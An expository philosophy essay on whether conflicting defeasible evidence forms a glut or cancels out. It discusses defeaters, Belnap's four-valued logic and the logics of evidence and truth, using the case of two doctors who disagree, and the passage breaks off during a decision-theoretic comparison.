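# Conflicting Defeasible Evidence: Contradiction or Cancellation?

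## Evidence, defeat and the kinds of conflict

Evidence conflicts when there is good but fallible evidence both for a claim and for its negation. In a common medical example, described in Carnielli and Rodrigues's *An epistemic approach to paraconsistency*, a patient asks two reliable doctors about the cause of some symptoms and gets two incompatible diagnoses. Those diagnoses could both be wrong, so Arenhart (2020), in *The evidence approach to paraconsistency versus the paraconsistent approach to evidence*, has one doctor conclude that the patient has a certain dangerous infection and the other conclude that the patient does not. Let A stand for "the patient is infected". Exactly one of A and not-A is true, and the patient has a reliable doctor's word for each.

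On one view, the patient now has support for both answers because each verdict keeps its force. This is an evidence glut, in which A and not-A both count as supported although only one of them is true. On the rival view, cancellation, equally strong verdicts neutralise each other. The patient then has an evidence gap, with support for neither answer, and ought to suspend judgment, which means taking neither side on a question one has considered.

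The problem also arises outside medicine. Carnielli and Rodrigues mention two reliable witnesses who contradict each other on a point crucial to a judge's decision, and the conflict between classical mechanics and electromagnetic field theory before Einstein's special relativity. Engineers and regulators face it in safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. If one good test supports a claim and another good test supports its denial, whoever approves the system has to know whether the claim can still lend any support to the rest of the argument.

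### Defeasible evidence and its defeaters

Both doctors supply defeasible evidence, which gives a good reason to believe a claim but can lose that force when the believer learns more. Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* starts with perception. If a wall looks grey, it is reasonable to conclude that it is grey, but the wall may be white and look grey only because the light is dim. Induction is also defeasible. A person who has seen many swans, all of them white, has a reason to believe that all swans are white. A black swan in Australia forces that person to retract the conclusion, even though every swan seen earlier was white. Deductive arguments are different, because anyone who gives up the conclusion must also give up a premise.

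The word "defeasible" came into philosophy from law. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology*, H. L. A. Hart applied it to contracts. Offer, acceptance and consideration normally make a contract, but fraud or incapacity can still void it. Almost all evidence is defeasible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Evidence*, even someone who correctly recognises a genuine mathematical proof might lose the right to believe its conclusion if expert mathematicians say it contains a flaw too subtle for that person to find.

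A defeater is a consideration that removes or weakens the support a reason gives. Pollock's distinction between rebutting and undercutting defeaters has become standard, and he illustrates both with the swans. Suppose that Herbert, an ornithologist, reports that not all swans are white. Ornithologists are usually right about birds, so his report is a reason to believe that the generalisation is false. A reason to believe the opposite conclusion is a rebutting defeater. Now suppose that Simon, whom the listener trusts, says that Herbert is incompetent. Simon has given no reason to think Herbert's claim false, since an incompetent ornithologist can be right by accident. He has given a reason to doubt that Herbert's report indicates the truth, which is an undercutting defeater. Simon's remark also restores the support that the white swans gave the generalisation, because it defeats Herbert's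 report.

In the medical case, the second doctor's verdict rebuts the first. If the laboratory called to say that the first doctor had tested another patient's blood, the call would undercut the first verdict instead. There would then be no conflict, because only the second verdict would still have a reason behind it. Pollock points out that rebutting is symmetrical and undercutting is not. If the second verdict counts against the first, the first counts equally against the second, but a doctor's verdict is no reason to doubt the laboratory's report of its own mistake. Because rebutting is symmetrical, the patient cannot settle the matter just by asking which verdict attacks the other.

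The exact wording of the definitions matters. In *The Structure of Defeat*, Graham and Lyons set out the version Pollock and Joseph Cruz gave in 1999. Let M be a state of a person, such as an experience or a belief, that gives the person a reason to believe p.

- Another state, M\*, is a defeater for that reason if and only if the person could be in M and M\* at once and the combined state is not a reason to believe p.
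- M\* is a rebutting defeater if it is a defeater and is also a reason to believe not-p.
- M\* is an undercutting defeater if it is a defeater and is also a reason to doubt or deny that the person would not be in M unless p were true.

Graham and Lyons object that these definitions leave no room for partial defeat, in which a reason lowers the justification for a belief without destroying it. (Pollock fixed this in later work.) They propose that a rebutting defeater for the belief that p is simply a reason to believe not-p. On the 1999 definition, calling the second doctor's verdict a defeater already implies that the two verdicts together give no reason to believe A, which is half of what a defender of cancellation needs to establish. The simpler definition is better for this dispute because it requires only that the second verdict be a reason to believe not-A, and so leaves open how much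 of the first doctor's support survives.

### Truth, evidence, total evidence and acceptance

Much of the argument over conflicting evidence turns on four statements that sound alike:

- A is true.
- There is some evidence for A.
- The total evidence supports A.
- It is rational to accept A.

No two of these are equivalent. A claim can be true without any evidence for it, and there can be evidence for a false claim. The patient may be infected before anyone has run a test, and a test may come back positive for a patient who is well. Carnielli and Rodrigues's notion of evidence likewise allows evidence that A is true even if A is false. They distinguish this from *conclusive* evidence, which establishes that a claim is true or false and eliminates any non-conclusive evidence on the other side. Conflict in their sense can therefore arise only among pieces of non-conclusive evidence.

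Total evidence is everything a person or group has to go on. One positive test is some evidence of infection, but if a patient also has five independent negative tests, the total evidence is against infection. Counting the results is not always enough, though. If all five negatives came from one spoiled batch of test kits, together they may be weaker evidence than the single positive. Gardiner (2021) makes the general point in *Evidence* that the overall force of a body of evidence depends on many interlocking factors.

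In an example from Graham and Lyons, two pieces of evidence together support a conclusion that neither would have suggested alone. Carol sees what looks like a red apple, but when she picks it up, it has the weight and texture of polished rock. Together, her two experiences are a reason to believe that it is a stone made to look like an apple. That conclusion accounts for both experiences, so we wouldn't say that Carol still has evidence on each side. The patient with two doctors may hope for a similar explanation, such as the discovery that the infection began between the two appointments, but until one is found, the patient has two verdicts and no account that explains both.

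In *Remarks on the Epistemic Interpretation of Paraconsistent Logic*, Nicolás Lo Guercio and Damian Szmuc (2018) criticize Carnielli and Rodrigues by distinguishing the parts of a body of evidence from the whole. They find it natural that some parts support A while others support not-A, but they call it incoherent to claim that the whole body makes it rational to accept both. So they grant that the patient has a reason for each answer, but deny that both reasons still support their answers once the patient has put them together.

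Acceptance is the most ambiguous of the four. Lo Guercio and Szmuc quote Robert Stalnaker's definition, by which accepting a proposition means treating it as true for some reason, which need not be evidence. A person may accept something to see where an argument leads. The patient might sensibly stay at home for a week as if infected, even if the evidence were perfectly balanced, because an outbreak would be worse than a wasted week. Lo Guercio and Szmuc set such practical acceptance aside and take the dispute to be about acceptance based on evidence alone. They read Carnielli and Rodrigues as evidentialists, who hold that a person's evidence fully determines which attitudes are justified. Under that assumption, if the evidence supports A, it is automatically rational to accept A.

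The reading was fair, since Carnielli and Rodrigues had written of accepting both members of a contradictory pair and had explained evidence as reasons for "believing in/accepting" a claim. But they also remarked in the same paper that an agent can be aware of evidence for A and still not believe A. Rodrigues and Carnielli (2022) replied to the criticism in *On Barrio, Lo Guercio, and Szmuc on Logics of Evidence and Truth* and clarified what they meant by evidence. They now insist that the availability of evidence for a proposition does not imply that it is rational to accept it. Pollock draws a related distinction between constructing an argument for a conclusion and deciding whether to believe it.

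The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Neither side says the patient should believe "I am infected and I am not". They disagree about whether each verdict still counts as support once the patient has both, and about what the patient may infer while the verdicts conflict.

### Four evidential situations

Support on both sides can sound like a contradiction in itself, and it is not one. Write E(A) for "there is evidence for A". The patient's situation is then:

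E(A) and E(not-A).

An actual contradiction would be:

E(A) and not-E(A).

In the patient's case, the "not" is inside the brackets and is part of what the second doctor concluded, whereas in the contradiction it is outside and denies that there is any evidence for A. One doctor found an infection and another found none. These are facts about two different doctors, so both can be true, and even the most conservative logician can accept them together.

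Since evidence for A and evidence for not-A can each be present or absent, there are four possible situations, which Carnielli and Rodrigues list.

| Situation | Evidence for A? | Evidence for not-A? | The patient's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only for | Yes | No | One doctor, who finds an infection |
| Only against | No | Yes | One doctor, who finds no infection |
| Both | Yes | Yes | Two doctors who disagree |
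| Neither | No | No | No doctor has examined the patient |

Having no evidence for A differs from having evidence for not-A. If nobody has examined a patient, there is no evidence of infection, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the patient is uninfected. A thorough search that finds nothing is evidence against infection, so it belongs in the row "only against".

The table records what evidence there is, but it does not settle what the total evidence supports in the row "both", which is where the two views disagree. Someone who believes in evidence gluts holds that the total supports both A and not-A. A defender of cancellation agrees that the two doctors have given conflicting verdicts but holds that, if the verdicts are equally strong, the total supports A no more than it would in the row "neither". "The total evidence supports A and the total evidence supports not-A" has the same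 form as the statement about the two doctors and is likewise formally consistent, so anyone who thinks that it is never true needs an argument about how support works.

### Explosion

A logical problem arises when people stop talking about the evidence and start reasoning from the claims it supports. They have good reason to do this, because further conclusions often depend on the claims themselves. If the patient is infected, the patient's family should be tested, and a doctor who wants to draw that conclusion reasons from "the patient is infected" rather than "there is evidence that the patient is infected". Records can also leave out this qualification, so a hospital database with entries from both doctors may contain both A and not-A.

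In classical logic, the logic of most textbooks, every statement follows from a statement and its negation. This rule is called explosion, and its proof takes three lines. Let B be any statement, for instance "the patient has a broken leg".

1. A, and also not-A. (These are the premises.)
2. A or B. (This follows from A, because an "or" statement is true if either part is.)
3. B. (This follows from line 2 and not-A, because if one of the two parts holds and it is not A, it must be B.)

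The proof derives the conclusion that a leg is broken from two opposed findings about an infection. With a different B, the same proof would derive the conclusion that both legs are sound. The argument is often named after the twentieth-century logician C. I. Lewis, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) traces it to William of Soissons in the twelfth century.

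Classical logicians can accept this result because they count an argument as valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. A and not-A are never true together, so the argument from them to B is valid, whatever B is. This defence works if statements are accepted as premises only when they are true. It doesn't apply to premises accepted because a reliable source vouched for them, since reliable sources sometimes vouch for both A and not-A.

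Carnielli and Rodrigues therefore test an inference differently, by asking whether there could be evidence for the premises and none for the conclusion. Explosion fails this test because neither doctor has looked at the patient's leg. The second line is sound, since evidence for A is also evidence for "A or B". The third line is faulty because it needs not-A to exclude A, and a fallible verdict that the patient is not infected does not rule out infection.

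Explosion is also useless as advice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* repeats a remark by the logicians Peter Schotch and Ray Jennings about David Hume, who confessed that he could neither correct his former opinions nor make them consistent. Telling Hume that every sentence would be true if all his opinions were true would not have helped him. He already knew that something was wrong but could not tell which opinion to give up, and the patient is in the same position.

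There are several ways to keep classical logic without reasoning from contradictory premises. One can leave "there is evidence that" in front of every statement, but this requires separate rules for what follows from evidence. One can accept one of the conflicting statements and discard the other. Or one can hold that opposed evidence cancels, and so assert neither A nor not-A. Arenhart concludes on grounds like these that evidence does not require a special logic.

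Anyone who wants to keep both statements and go on reasoning from them needs a paraconsistent logic, a logic in which explosion fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a practical argument for using one with large databases. Data-entry errors and multiple sources introduce contradictions, and no general procedure can find them all, so some will stay hidden and could generate spurious answers to queries. Physicists have also reasoned from inconsistent theories, without any formal system for doing so. In Niels Bohr's theory of the atom, an electron orbits the nucleus without radiating energy, but the theory also included Maxwell's equations, which imply that an orbiting electron must radiate. No one used this contradiction to infer arbitrary claims about electrons.

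Using a paraconsistent logic does not commit anyone to dialetheism, the doctrine that some contradictions are true. Carnielli and Rodrigues reject it. They take the contradiction between the two doctors as a sign that something went wrong in gathering the evidence and that further investigation is necessary.

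## The view that conflicting evidence is a glut

### Belnap's four values

The formal logic behind this view began with databases. In *How a computer should think* (1977), the logician Nuel Belnap considered a computer that answers questions from a store of information that may be incomplete or contradictory. The computer cannot check its entries against the world, so it keeps track only of what people have told it. It gives each sentence A one of four values:

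- T: someone has told it that A is true, and nobody has told it that A is false.
- F: someone has told it that A is false, and nobody has told it that A is true.
- B, for "both": it has heard that A is true and also that A is false.
- N, for "neither": it has heard nothing about A.

Rodrigues (2023), in *What do 'evidence' and 'truth' mean*, stresses that T and F stand for "told true" and "told false" and do not describe reality. A hospital computer that holds only the first doctor's report gives "the patient is infected" the value T, even if the patient is well. When the second doctor's report arrives, the value changes to B, not to N, which the sentence would have if nobody had examined the patient.

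To work out the value of a longer sentence, the computer checks separately for grounds for its truth and grounds for its falsity. It has grounds for the truth of "A and C" if it has been told that both are true, and grounds for its falsity if it has been told that at least one is false. It has grounds for the truth of "A or C" if it has been told that at least one is true, and grounds for its falsity if it has been told that both are false. "Not" swaps the two kinds of grounds. Suppose that A, "the patient is infected", has the value B, and that C, "the patient has a broken leg", has the value N. Then "A and C" has the value F, because the second doctor's report gives grounds for its falsity and there are no grounds for its truth. "A or C" has the value T. The doctors' conflict over A therefore doesn't make every sentence that contains A contradictory.

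Belnap ordered the four values in two ways. The first order runs from worst to best for someone who hopes that A is true. F is at the bottom and T is at the top, where the computer has heard that A is true "with no muddying of the waters". B and N lie between them, and neither ranks above the other. The second order is by amount of information, with N at the bottom and B at the top. These two orders help to explain why people disagree about the patient with two doctors. Cancellation in effect replaces B with N. Someone who only wants to know whether to believe the patient has the infection may see little difference between the two values, but for someone keeping the medical record they are at opposite ends of the information order.

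Four values are enough for one computer but not for a network. Suppose that one hospital's computer gives A the value T, another's gives it B, and both report to a central machine. If the central machine recorded only B, it would lose the information that one hospital had no report against infection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Truth Values*, the central machine needs a separate value for each of the sixteen sets of values it might receive. Logicians still apply the four-valued system to databases. *Belnap-Dunn Logic and Query Answering in Inconsistent Databases with Null Values* (Middelburg 2023) uses an expanded version of it for databases that contain contradictions and blank entries.

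### The Basic Logic of Evidence

Belnap's computer records whatever anyone types into it, even sentences that aren't evidence of anything. Carnielli and Rodrigues asked what property A and not-A could share when someone reasons from both, if they cannot both be true. The property had to be weaker than truth, and they chose evidence.

Carnielli and Rodrigues modelled their Basic Logic of Evidence (BLE) on intuitionistic logic, which many logicians explain in terms of proof. On that explanation, an inference is valid if it turns proofs of its premises into a proof of its conclusion. Carnielli and Rodrigues replaced proof with evidence, so BLE's rules preserve evidence instead of truth. They leave it to doctors, physicists and archaeologists to decide what counts as evidence in their own fields.

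The rules for "and", "or" and "if" are familiar. Evidence for A and evidence for B together give evidence for "A and B", and evidence for "A and B" is evidence for each part. When two doctors disagree, the first of these rules gives evidence for "A and not-A", a step that other philosophers dispute. Evidence for A is also evidence for "A or B". If supposing that there is evidence for A leads to evidence for B, there is evidence for "if A then B". A and B need not be related, so evidence for B alone is enough to support "if A then B".

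Negation needs its own rules because a lack of evidence for A is not evidence against A. Carnielli and Rodrigues therefore ask directly what would be sufficient evidence against each kind of statement.

| Statement | Evidence that it is true | Evidence that it is false |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Evidence for A and evidence for B | Evidence for not-A, or evidence for not-B |
| A or B | Evidence for A, or evidence for B | Evidence for not-A and evidence for not-B |
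| If A then B | A way to get from evidence for A to evidence for B | Evidence for A and evidence for not-B |
| Not-A | Evidence for not-A | Evidence for A |

The entry for the truth of "A or B" is debatable. A doctor may have good evidence that a rash comes from either an infection or an allergy, without evidence for either one alone. The mathematical models of BLE exclude this case, because in them an "or" statement has evidence only if one of its parts does. The rules of BLE are less restrictive, because they don't allow us to derive "it is an infection" from "it is an infection or an allergy". Carnielli and Rodrigues say that the meaning of BLE lies in its rules and that the models are only a tool for proving results about the rules.

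BLE has the same valid inferences as N4, a logic that grew out of David Nelson's work on the foundations of arithmetic. In intuitionistic logic, a mathematician proves not-A by deriving a contradiction from A. Nelson wanted refutations to be as direct as proofs, for instance by requiring that anyone who refutes "A and B" can refute A or can refute B. Although his purpose was different, evidence against a claim is likewise independent of evidence for it. *Paraconsistent Logic, Evidence, and Justification* (Fitting 2017) later formalized the informal idea of evidence by translating BLE into a modal logic with a symbol for "there is implicit evidence for", and then into a second logic that makes the evidence explicit. Both logics allow evidence for contradictory statements.

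### Why three classical rules fail

A model of BLE gives each statement the value 1 if there is evidence for it and 0 if there is none. In classical logic the value of A fixes the value of not-A, but in BLE both can be 1 and both can be 0. This is all it takes to construct a countermodel to explosion, that is, a situation in which the premises of the rule hold and its conclusion does not:

A = 1, not-A = 1, B = 0.

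This is the broken leg case again. Each doctor's verdict is evidence for one of the premises, but nobody has looked at the leg, so there is no evidence for B.

Excluded middle, the rule that "A or not-A" always holds, fails in the opposite situation, where A = 0 and not-A = 0. An unexamined patient is either infected or not, but there is no evidence for either answer. Carnielli, Coniglio and Rodrigues, in *On formal aspects of the epistemic approach to paraconsistency*, describe the two failures as mirror images, since in classical logic everything follows from "A and not-A", and "A or not-A" follows from everything. Logicians call a logic without excluded middle *paracomplete*, so BLE is both paraconsistent and paracomplete.

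Negation introduction is the classical rule that if A leads to both B and not-B, then A is false. Accepting this rule would restore much of explosion. Since there is evidence that the patient is infected, there is evidence for "if the leg is broken, the patient is infected". The other doctor's verdict likewise gives evidence for "if the leg is broken, the patient is not infected". Negation introduction would then let us conclude that the leg is not broken. By the same reasoning, we could derive the negation of any statement from the doctors' disagreement.

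BLE also blocks a more useful inference, disjunctive syllogism, which goes from "A or B" and not-A to B. This was the faulty last step in the proof of explosion. It is unavailable even when nobody contests A, because BLE cannot express the premise that there is *no* evidence for A. This is a serious limitation, since doctors and engineers rule out possibilities this way all the time.

In return, contradictions stay easy to trace. Carnielli and Rodrigues prove that if there is evidence both for and against a complex statement, then there is evidence both for and against at least one of the simple statements it contains. So someone who finds a contradictory conclusion in a long report can look for the simple claim on which the sources conflict. The converse doesn't hold. If there is evidence both for and against p, but only favourable evidence for q, then there is evidence for "p or q" and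 none against it.

### An operator for conclusive evidence

Doctors treat some facts about a patient as settled, and there is no reason to give up disjunctive syllogism or any other classical rule when reasoning about those facts. To keep these rules for settled facts, Carnielli and Rodrigues borrowed a solution from Newton da Costa, the Brazilian logician who developed some of the first paraconsistent logics in the 1960s. Da Costa divided sentences into those that obey classical logic and those that do not, and marked the difference within the logical language itself.

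The mark here is ◦, and ◦A means that the evidence about A is conclusive. It does not tell us which way the evidence points. "◦A and A" means that A is true, and "◦A and not-A" means that A is false. Carnielli and Rodrigues add two rules to BLE:

- From ◦A, A and not-A, infer any statement B.
- If B follows from A, and B also follows from not-A, infer B from ◦A.

These are explosion and excluded middle, restricted to statements that carry the mark. The resulting system is LETJ, the first of the *logics of evidence and truth*. (The J stands for the intuitionistic logic on which it builds.)

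Disjunctive syllogism shows how the mark restores classical reasoning. Suppose we have ◦A, not-A, and "A or B". If A holds, then ◦A, A and not-A together yield B by the restricted form of explosion. If B holds, we already have it, so B follows either way. More generally, any classically valid argument is valid in LETJ if all its simple statements carry the mark.

Adding the mark to Belnap's four situations gives six, as Rodrigues sets out.

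| Situation | A | not-A | ◦A | The patient's case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some evidence for | Yes | No | No | One doctor, who finds an infection |
| Some evidence against | No | Yes | No | One doctor, who finds no infection |
| Conflicting evidence | Yes | Yes | No | Two doctors who disagree |
| No evidence | No | No | No | No doctor has examined the patient |
| Conclusive evidence for | Yes | No | Yes | A decisive test finds an infection |
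| Conclusive evidence against | No | Yes | Yes | A decisive test finds no infection |

A patient who has seen one doctor has evidence on one side only, but that does not make the evidence conclusive. In LETJ, one cannot derive ◦A from premises that do not contain ◦. Carnielli and Rodrigues deliberately left out a rule that would allow this, because whether a test settles a diagnosis is a medical question.

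### The two doctors before and after a conclusive test

Suppose both doctors also agree that the patient's rash comes from an infection or an allergy, that the family needs testing if the patient is infected, and that the patient may go back to work if not infected. The table lists what someone can infer in LETJ before a decisive test and after each possible result.

| Conclusion | Before the test | After a negative result | After a positive result |
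|---|---|---|---|
| The patient is infected | Yes | No | Yes |
| The patient is not infected | Yes | Yes | No |
| The family needs testing | Yes | No | Yes |
| The patient may go back to work | Yes | Yes | No |
| The patient has an allergy | No | Yes | No |
| The patient has a broken leg | No | No | No |

Before the test, the conflict spreads to whatever depends on the diagnosis, but not to the leg. There is therefore evidence for testing the family and also for sending the patient back to work. "Yes" in this column means only that there is evidence for the conclusion, and LETJ does not determine which conclusion to act on. Grandinetti and Rodrigues (2026), in *A Kleene-inspired sequent system for a minimal logic of evidence and truth*, say that a person merely admits the contradictory evidence in order to reason in its presence.

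In classical logic, "infection or allergy" and the second doctor's verdict would together imply an allergy, but in LETJ they don't, because the first doctor's verdict still stands. The inference becomes valid after a conclusive negative result. Even then, the allergy is not conclusively established, because the doctors may be wrong that the rash had one of these two causes.

The negative result also has to remove the first doctor's verdict, since conclusive evidence is supposed to eliminate any evidence on the other side. (This differs from cancellation in the rival view's sense, because one side wins.) But the rules of LETJ do not remove the losing verdict, so somebody has to delete it. Adding a premise never invalidates an inference in LETJ, so if someone enters ◦A and leaves both verdicts in the record, everything follows, including the broken leg.

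This gap appears in the models Rodrigues uses to represent a database over time. In these models, whatever holds at one stage also holds at every later stage, and ◦A requires that only one of A and not-A hold from then on. Once a database contains both A and not-A, no later stage can contain ◦A. The models can therefore represent a patient who has a decisive test after seeing one doctor, but not after seeing two doctors who disagree. LETJ determines what follows from a record at a given moment, but we would also need a theory of revision to describe how the patient's record changes when the test comes back.

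The mark is also risky. If a laboratory marks two tests as conclusive and they contradict each other, the record explodes as it would in classical logic. LETJ's protection therefore depends on the user's judgment about what is settled.

### Later systems

LETJ now belongs to a family of logics. The smallest, LETF⁻, adds ◦ and its two rules to the four-valued logic of Belnap and J. Michael Dunn, and has no conditional. LETF adds a second operator, ●, where ●A means there is no conclusive evidence about A.

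In all these systems, conclusiveness fails to carry over from simple statements to complex ones. Given ◦A and ◦B, the statement "A and B" behaves classically, but ◦(A and B) does not follow. Coniglio and Rodrigues (2022), in *On six-valued logics of evidence and truth expanding Belnap-Dunn four-valued logic*, study a version, LETF⁺, in which conclusiveness does carry over and the six situations become six values. If a decisive test shows that the patient is infected, then "the patient is infected or has a broken leg" is conclusively true, whatever the evidence about the leg. If the test shows no infection, the "or" statement remains open because the leg might still be broken. As with Belnap's values, a table gives the value of a complex statement from the values of its parts. This isn't possible in LETF⁻, where the values of A and not-A do not determine the value of ◦A.

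Work on the family has continued in 2026. *Positive, Negative, and Reliable Information in a First-Order Logic* (2026) is about a logic with "all" and "some", which a database needs if its entries concern many patients. It also notes that LETF⁺ differs only in its choice of symbols from Six, a logic from research in algebra. *On Many-logic modal structures and information-based logics* (2026) describes ◦ as a kind of certification, meaning that someone has marked the information about A as reliable. This reading is closer to Belnap's computer. It is also easier to apply, because a hospital can more easily check whether a result has a certificate than whether it is beyond doubt.

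*Analytic proofs for logics of evidence and truth* (Carnielli, Frade and Rodrigues, 2024) gives a mechanical procedure for deciding whether any inference is valid in LETF. Grandinetti and Rodrigues do the same for LETF⁻ with a system that works backwards from the inference. At each step it breaks a complex statement into simpler ones, keeping a copy of the original in case the search needs it again. For example, the inference from A and not-A to B is invalid when A and B are simple statements, because there is nothing to break up and B is not among the premises. If ◦A is also a premise, the rule for ◦ requires checking whether A and not-A each follow from the premises. Both are premises, so the inference is valid.

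### Evidence gluts and true contradictions

Philosophers often use "glut" for a statement that is both true and false, and dialetheism is the thesis that such statements exist. Its best-known defender, Graham Priest, gives the liar sentence, "this sentence is false", as an example. If it is true, it is false, and if it is false, it is true, so Priest concludes that it is both. A dialetheist needs a paraconsistent logic because otherwise one true contradiction would make everything true.

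An evidence glut doesn't require a true contradiction, since one of the two doctors is wrong. Carnielli and Rodrigues (2015), in *Towards a Philosophical Understanding of the Logics of Formal Inconsistency*, call such contradictions "epistemological" and trace them to our cognitive apparatus, faulty measuring instruments, the way instruments interact with what they measure, or simple mistakes. They don't think the paradoxes show that reality is contradictory either. In their view, we learn something from the liar sentence about languages of a certain kind.

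LETJ reflects this position. Carnielli and Rodrigues express a true contradiction as "A and not-A" together with ◦(A and not-A), where ◦ marks conclusive evidence. From "A and not-A" we can infer not-A, and so "A or not-A", which in LETJ is equivalent to "not (A and not-A)". We now have a marked statement together with its negation, and in LETJ everything follows from such a pair. A true contradiction therefore entails everything in LETJ, as it does in classical logic, although conflicting evidence alone does not.

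The mark also gives dialetheists a way to say that an ordinary statement is *just* true. This is otherwise hard because, if some statements are both true and false, calling a statement true leaves open whether it is also false. In LETJ, "A and ◦A" excludes not-A. Carnielli and Rodrigues point out that a dialetheist could use the mark by reading "A and not-A" as "A is both true and false" and "A and ◦A" as "A is only true".

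They do not claim to have refuted dialetheism. They think no purely philosophical argument can establish whether reality contains contradictions, and they grant that their interpretation of LETJ would fail if someone confirmed that it does. They consider such a confirmation very unlikely and say that much of science and philosophy would collapse along with their interpretation.

### Barrio's objection

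If a dialetheist can borrow LETJ, it is hard to see how LETJ rules out dialetheism. Eduardo Barrio (2018), in *Models & Proofs*, argues that it does not. He distinguishes a pure logic, a mathematical structure of rules and models, from its interpretations. For example, logicians have used the same three-valued tables both for statements that are neither true nor false and for statements that are both. Barrio thinks that BLE and LETJ can also be interpreted in more than one way.

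His main argument starts from the equivalence of BLE and N4. N4 has models that use Belnap's four values, which we can read as "only true", "only false", "both true and false" and "neither". On this reading, the countermodel to explosion has a statement A that is both true and false and a statement B that is not true. ◦A then means that A is not a dialetheia, that is, not a true contradiction. The restricted form of explosion remains reasonable, because a statement that is not a dialetheia cannot be true along with its negation. The rules therefore give no reason to prefer the reading in terms of evidence.

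Barrio adds a dilemma about the classical part of LETJ, which applies to marked statements. Suppose every logic has one correct interpretation, and that for classical logic it is in terms of truth. Either the classical part of LETJ is about truth, in which case LETJ is not only about evidence, or it is about something else, in which case LETJ has not really recovered classical logic.

Barrio reports Carnielli's reply that the marked part of LETJ captures the strongest kind of evidence. He responds that even the strongest evidence differs from truth, so if we can read classical logic as being about such evidence, it has no single correct interpretation either. I find the dilemma less damaging than it looks, because Carnielli and Rodrigues have always presented LETJ as a logic of evidence *and* truth, with ◦ marking the change from one to the other.

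Rodrigues accepted in reply that one formal system can have several interpretations. The part of BLE without negation fits both constructive proof and evidence.

With that concession, little of the formal dispute remains. Barrio is right that the rules of LETJ do not exclude true contradictions, and he calls the evidential interpretation interesting and useful. Whether LETJ excludes them depends on what its symbols mean, and Carnielli and Rodrigues supply that meaning from outside the rules. The argument has since moved to what an interpretation is. *Philosophical Interpretations Matter* attributes to Arenhart the view that interpreting a logic is just a way of applying it, and argues instead that interpretation has a separate and crucial role.

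Barrio's point has a consequence for the patient that he does not draw. If the rules do not force us to read A = 1 as "A is true", they do not force us to read it as "the total evidence supports A" either. It could mean only that a doctor has asserted A. On that reading, a defender of cancellation could accept the countermodel to explosion as a correct description of the medical record and still hold that the two verdicts together support nothing. BLE and LETJ show that someone can keep both verdicts and reason from them without absurdity, but not that both verdicts still provide support.

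That depends on the notion of evidence, which Rodrigues and Carnielli revised in reply to Barrio and to Lo Guercio and Szmuc. They now base the epistemic side of their approach on the idea of a justification that may be partial or wrong. Rodrigues defines evidence for A as A together with information that people consider a justification for A, even if the justification is bad. One of his examples of conflicting evidence is the age of the Earth. Scientists put it at about 4.5 billion years, creationists at less than ten thousand, and both offer justifications on the web.

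This definition makes evidence gluts easy to find but less significant. The two doctors were interesting because both were reliable and each gave the patient a good reason for a belief. A creationist website gives nobody a good reason to believe that the Earth is young. If it still counts as evidence, then we can infer very little about what either side supports from the fact that there is evidence on both sides, and a defender of cancellation need not deny that fact.

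## The view that opposed evidence cancels

Lo Guercio and Szmuc argue that two opposed and equally strong verdicts support neither answer once the patient has heard both. They defend suspension of judgment directly. They also argue that the rules of BLE, together with some plausible assumptions, lead to a theory of rationality that is controversial even among philosophers with a permissive view of evidence.

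### The argument from defeat

The direct argument has four steps.

1. Evidence for A is evidence against not-A, and evidence for not-A is evidence against A.
2. Evidence for A is therefore a rebutting defeater for evidence for not-A, and the reverse.
3. If the evidence on one side is stronger, the total evidence supports that side.
4. If the two sides are equally strong, each neutralises the other, and the total evidence supports suspending judgment.

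The last two steps cover every case, so if the argument is sound, the total evidence never supports both A and not-A.

Carnielli and Rodrigues accept the first step, because BLE has a rule by which evidence for A is evidence that not-A is false. The second step depends on how "defeater" is defined. Lo Guercio and Szmuc quote Pollock's 1999 definition, on which a defeater leaves no reason to believe the original claim. Weak evidence for not-A still leaves a reason to believe A when the evidence for A is strong, so on this definition the second step fails in one direction when the sides are unequal, and it assumes part of the conclusion when they are equal. Graham and Lyons's simpler definition makes the second step true, but the argument then depends on the fourth step.

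The third step fits how people treat unequal evidence. Suppose the first doctor is a specialist with thirty years' experience of this infection and the second is a student on a first placement. The patient should believe the specialist, perhaps with slightly less confidence than before. BLE cannot represent this, because it gives both A and not-A the value 1, just as when the doctors are equally good. *Measuring evidence* (Rodrigues, Bueno-Soler and Carnielli, 2020) later took a probabilistic approach to LETF, which offers a way to represent one side as stronger.

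In support of the fourth step, Lo Guercio and Szmuc argue that equal evidence leaves the patient with balanced reasons for and against accepting A, and likewise for not-A, so the patient should accept neither. They add that many epistemologists think a belief is justified only if it meets a "no-defeater condition". On one version, the believer must not think that the belief is defeated, or be disposed to think so after reflection. On another, there must be no true proposition that, if learned, would (or should) lead the believer to think that the belief is defeated. If the patient has heard the first doctor's verdict but has not yet opened the second doctor's letter, the patient's belief in the infection meets the first condition but not the second. Once the patient has read the letter, the belief fails both.

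It is puzzling that two verdicts can defeat each other. If the first removes the second's force, the second seems to have none left to defeat the first. Lo Guercio and Szmuc assume that the verdicts defeat each other at the same time, as in Pollock's principle of collective defeat. This assumption is reasonable when nothing distinguishes the two doctors, because any other outcome would favour one of them for no reason.

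### Believing truths and avoiding falsehoods

Lo Guercio and Szmuc also defend suspension by asking why anyone should follow the evidence at all. On a common view, people form beliefs with two basic aims, to reach the truth and to avoid falsehood, and following the evidence usually serves both. When the evidence is balanced, it no longer helps anyone reach the truth about A, but the patient can still avoid falsehood by suspending judgment. Someone who accepts both A and not-A is certain to accept something false.

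They conclude that accepting a contradictory pair contributes to neither aim. This isn't quite right, because exactly one of A and not-A is true, so someone who accepts both is certain to accept one truth as well as one falsehood. Whether accepting both is worthwhile depends on the value *t* of accepting a truth and the disvalue *f* of accepting a falsehood. Suppose that the balanced evidence makes A and not-A equally probable.

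| Response | Truths accepted | Falsehoods accepted | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only one of them | 1 or 0 | 0 or 1 | (*t* − *f*)/2 |
| Accept A and accept not-A | 1 | 1 | *t* − *f* |
| Suspend judgment | 0 | 0 | 0 |

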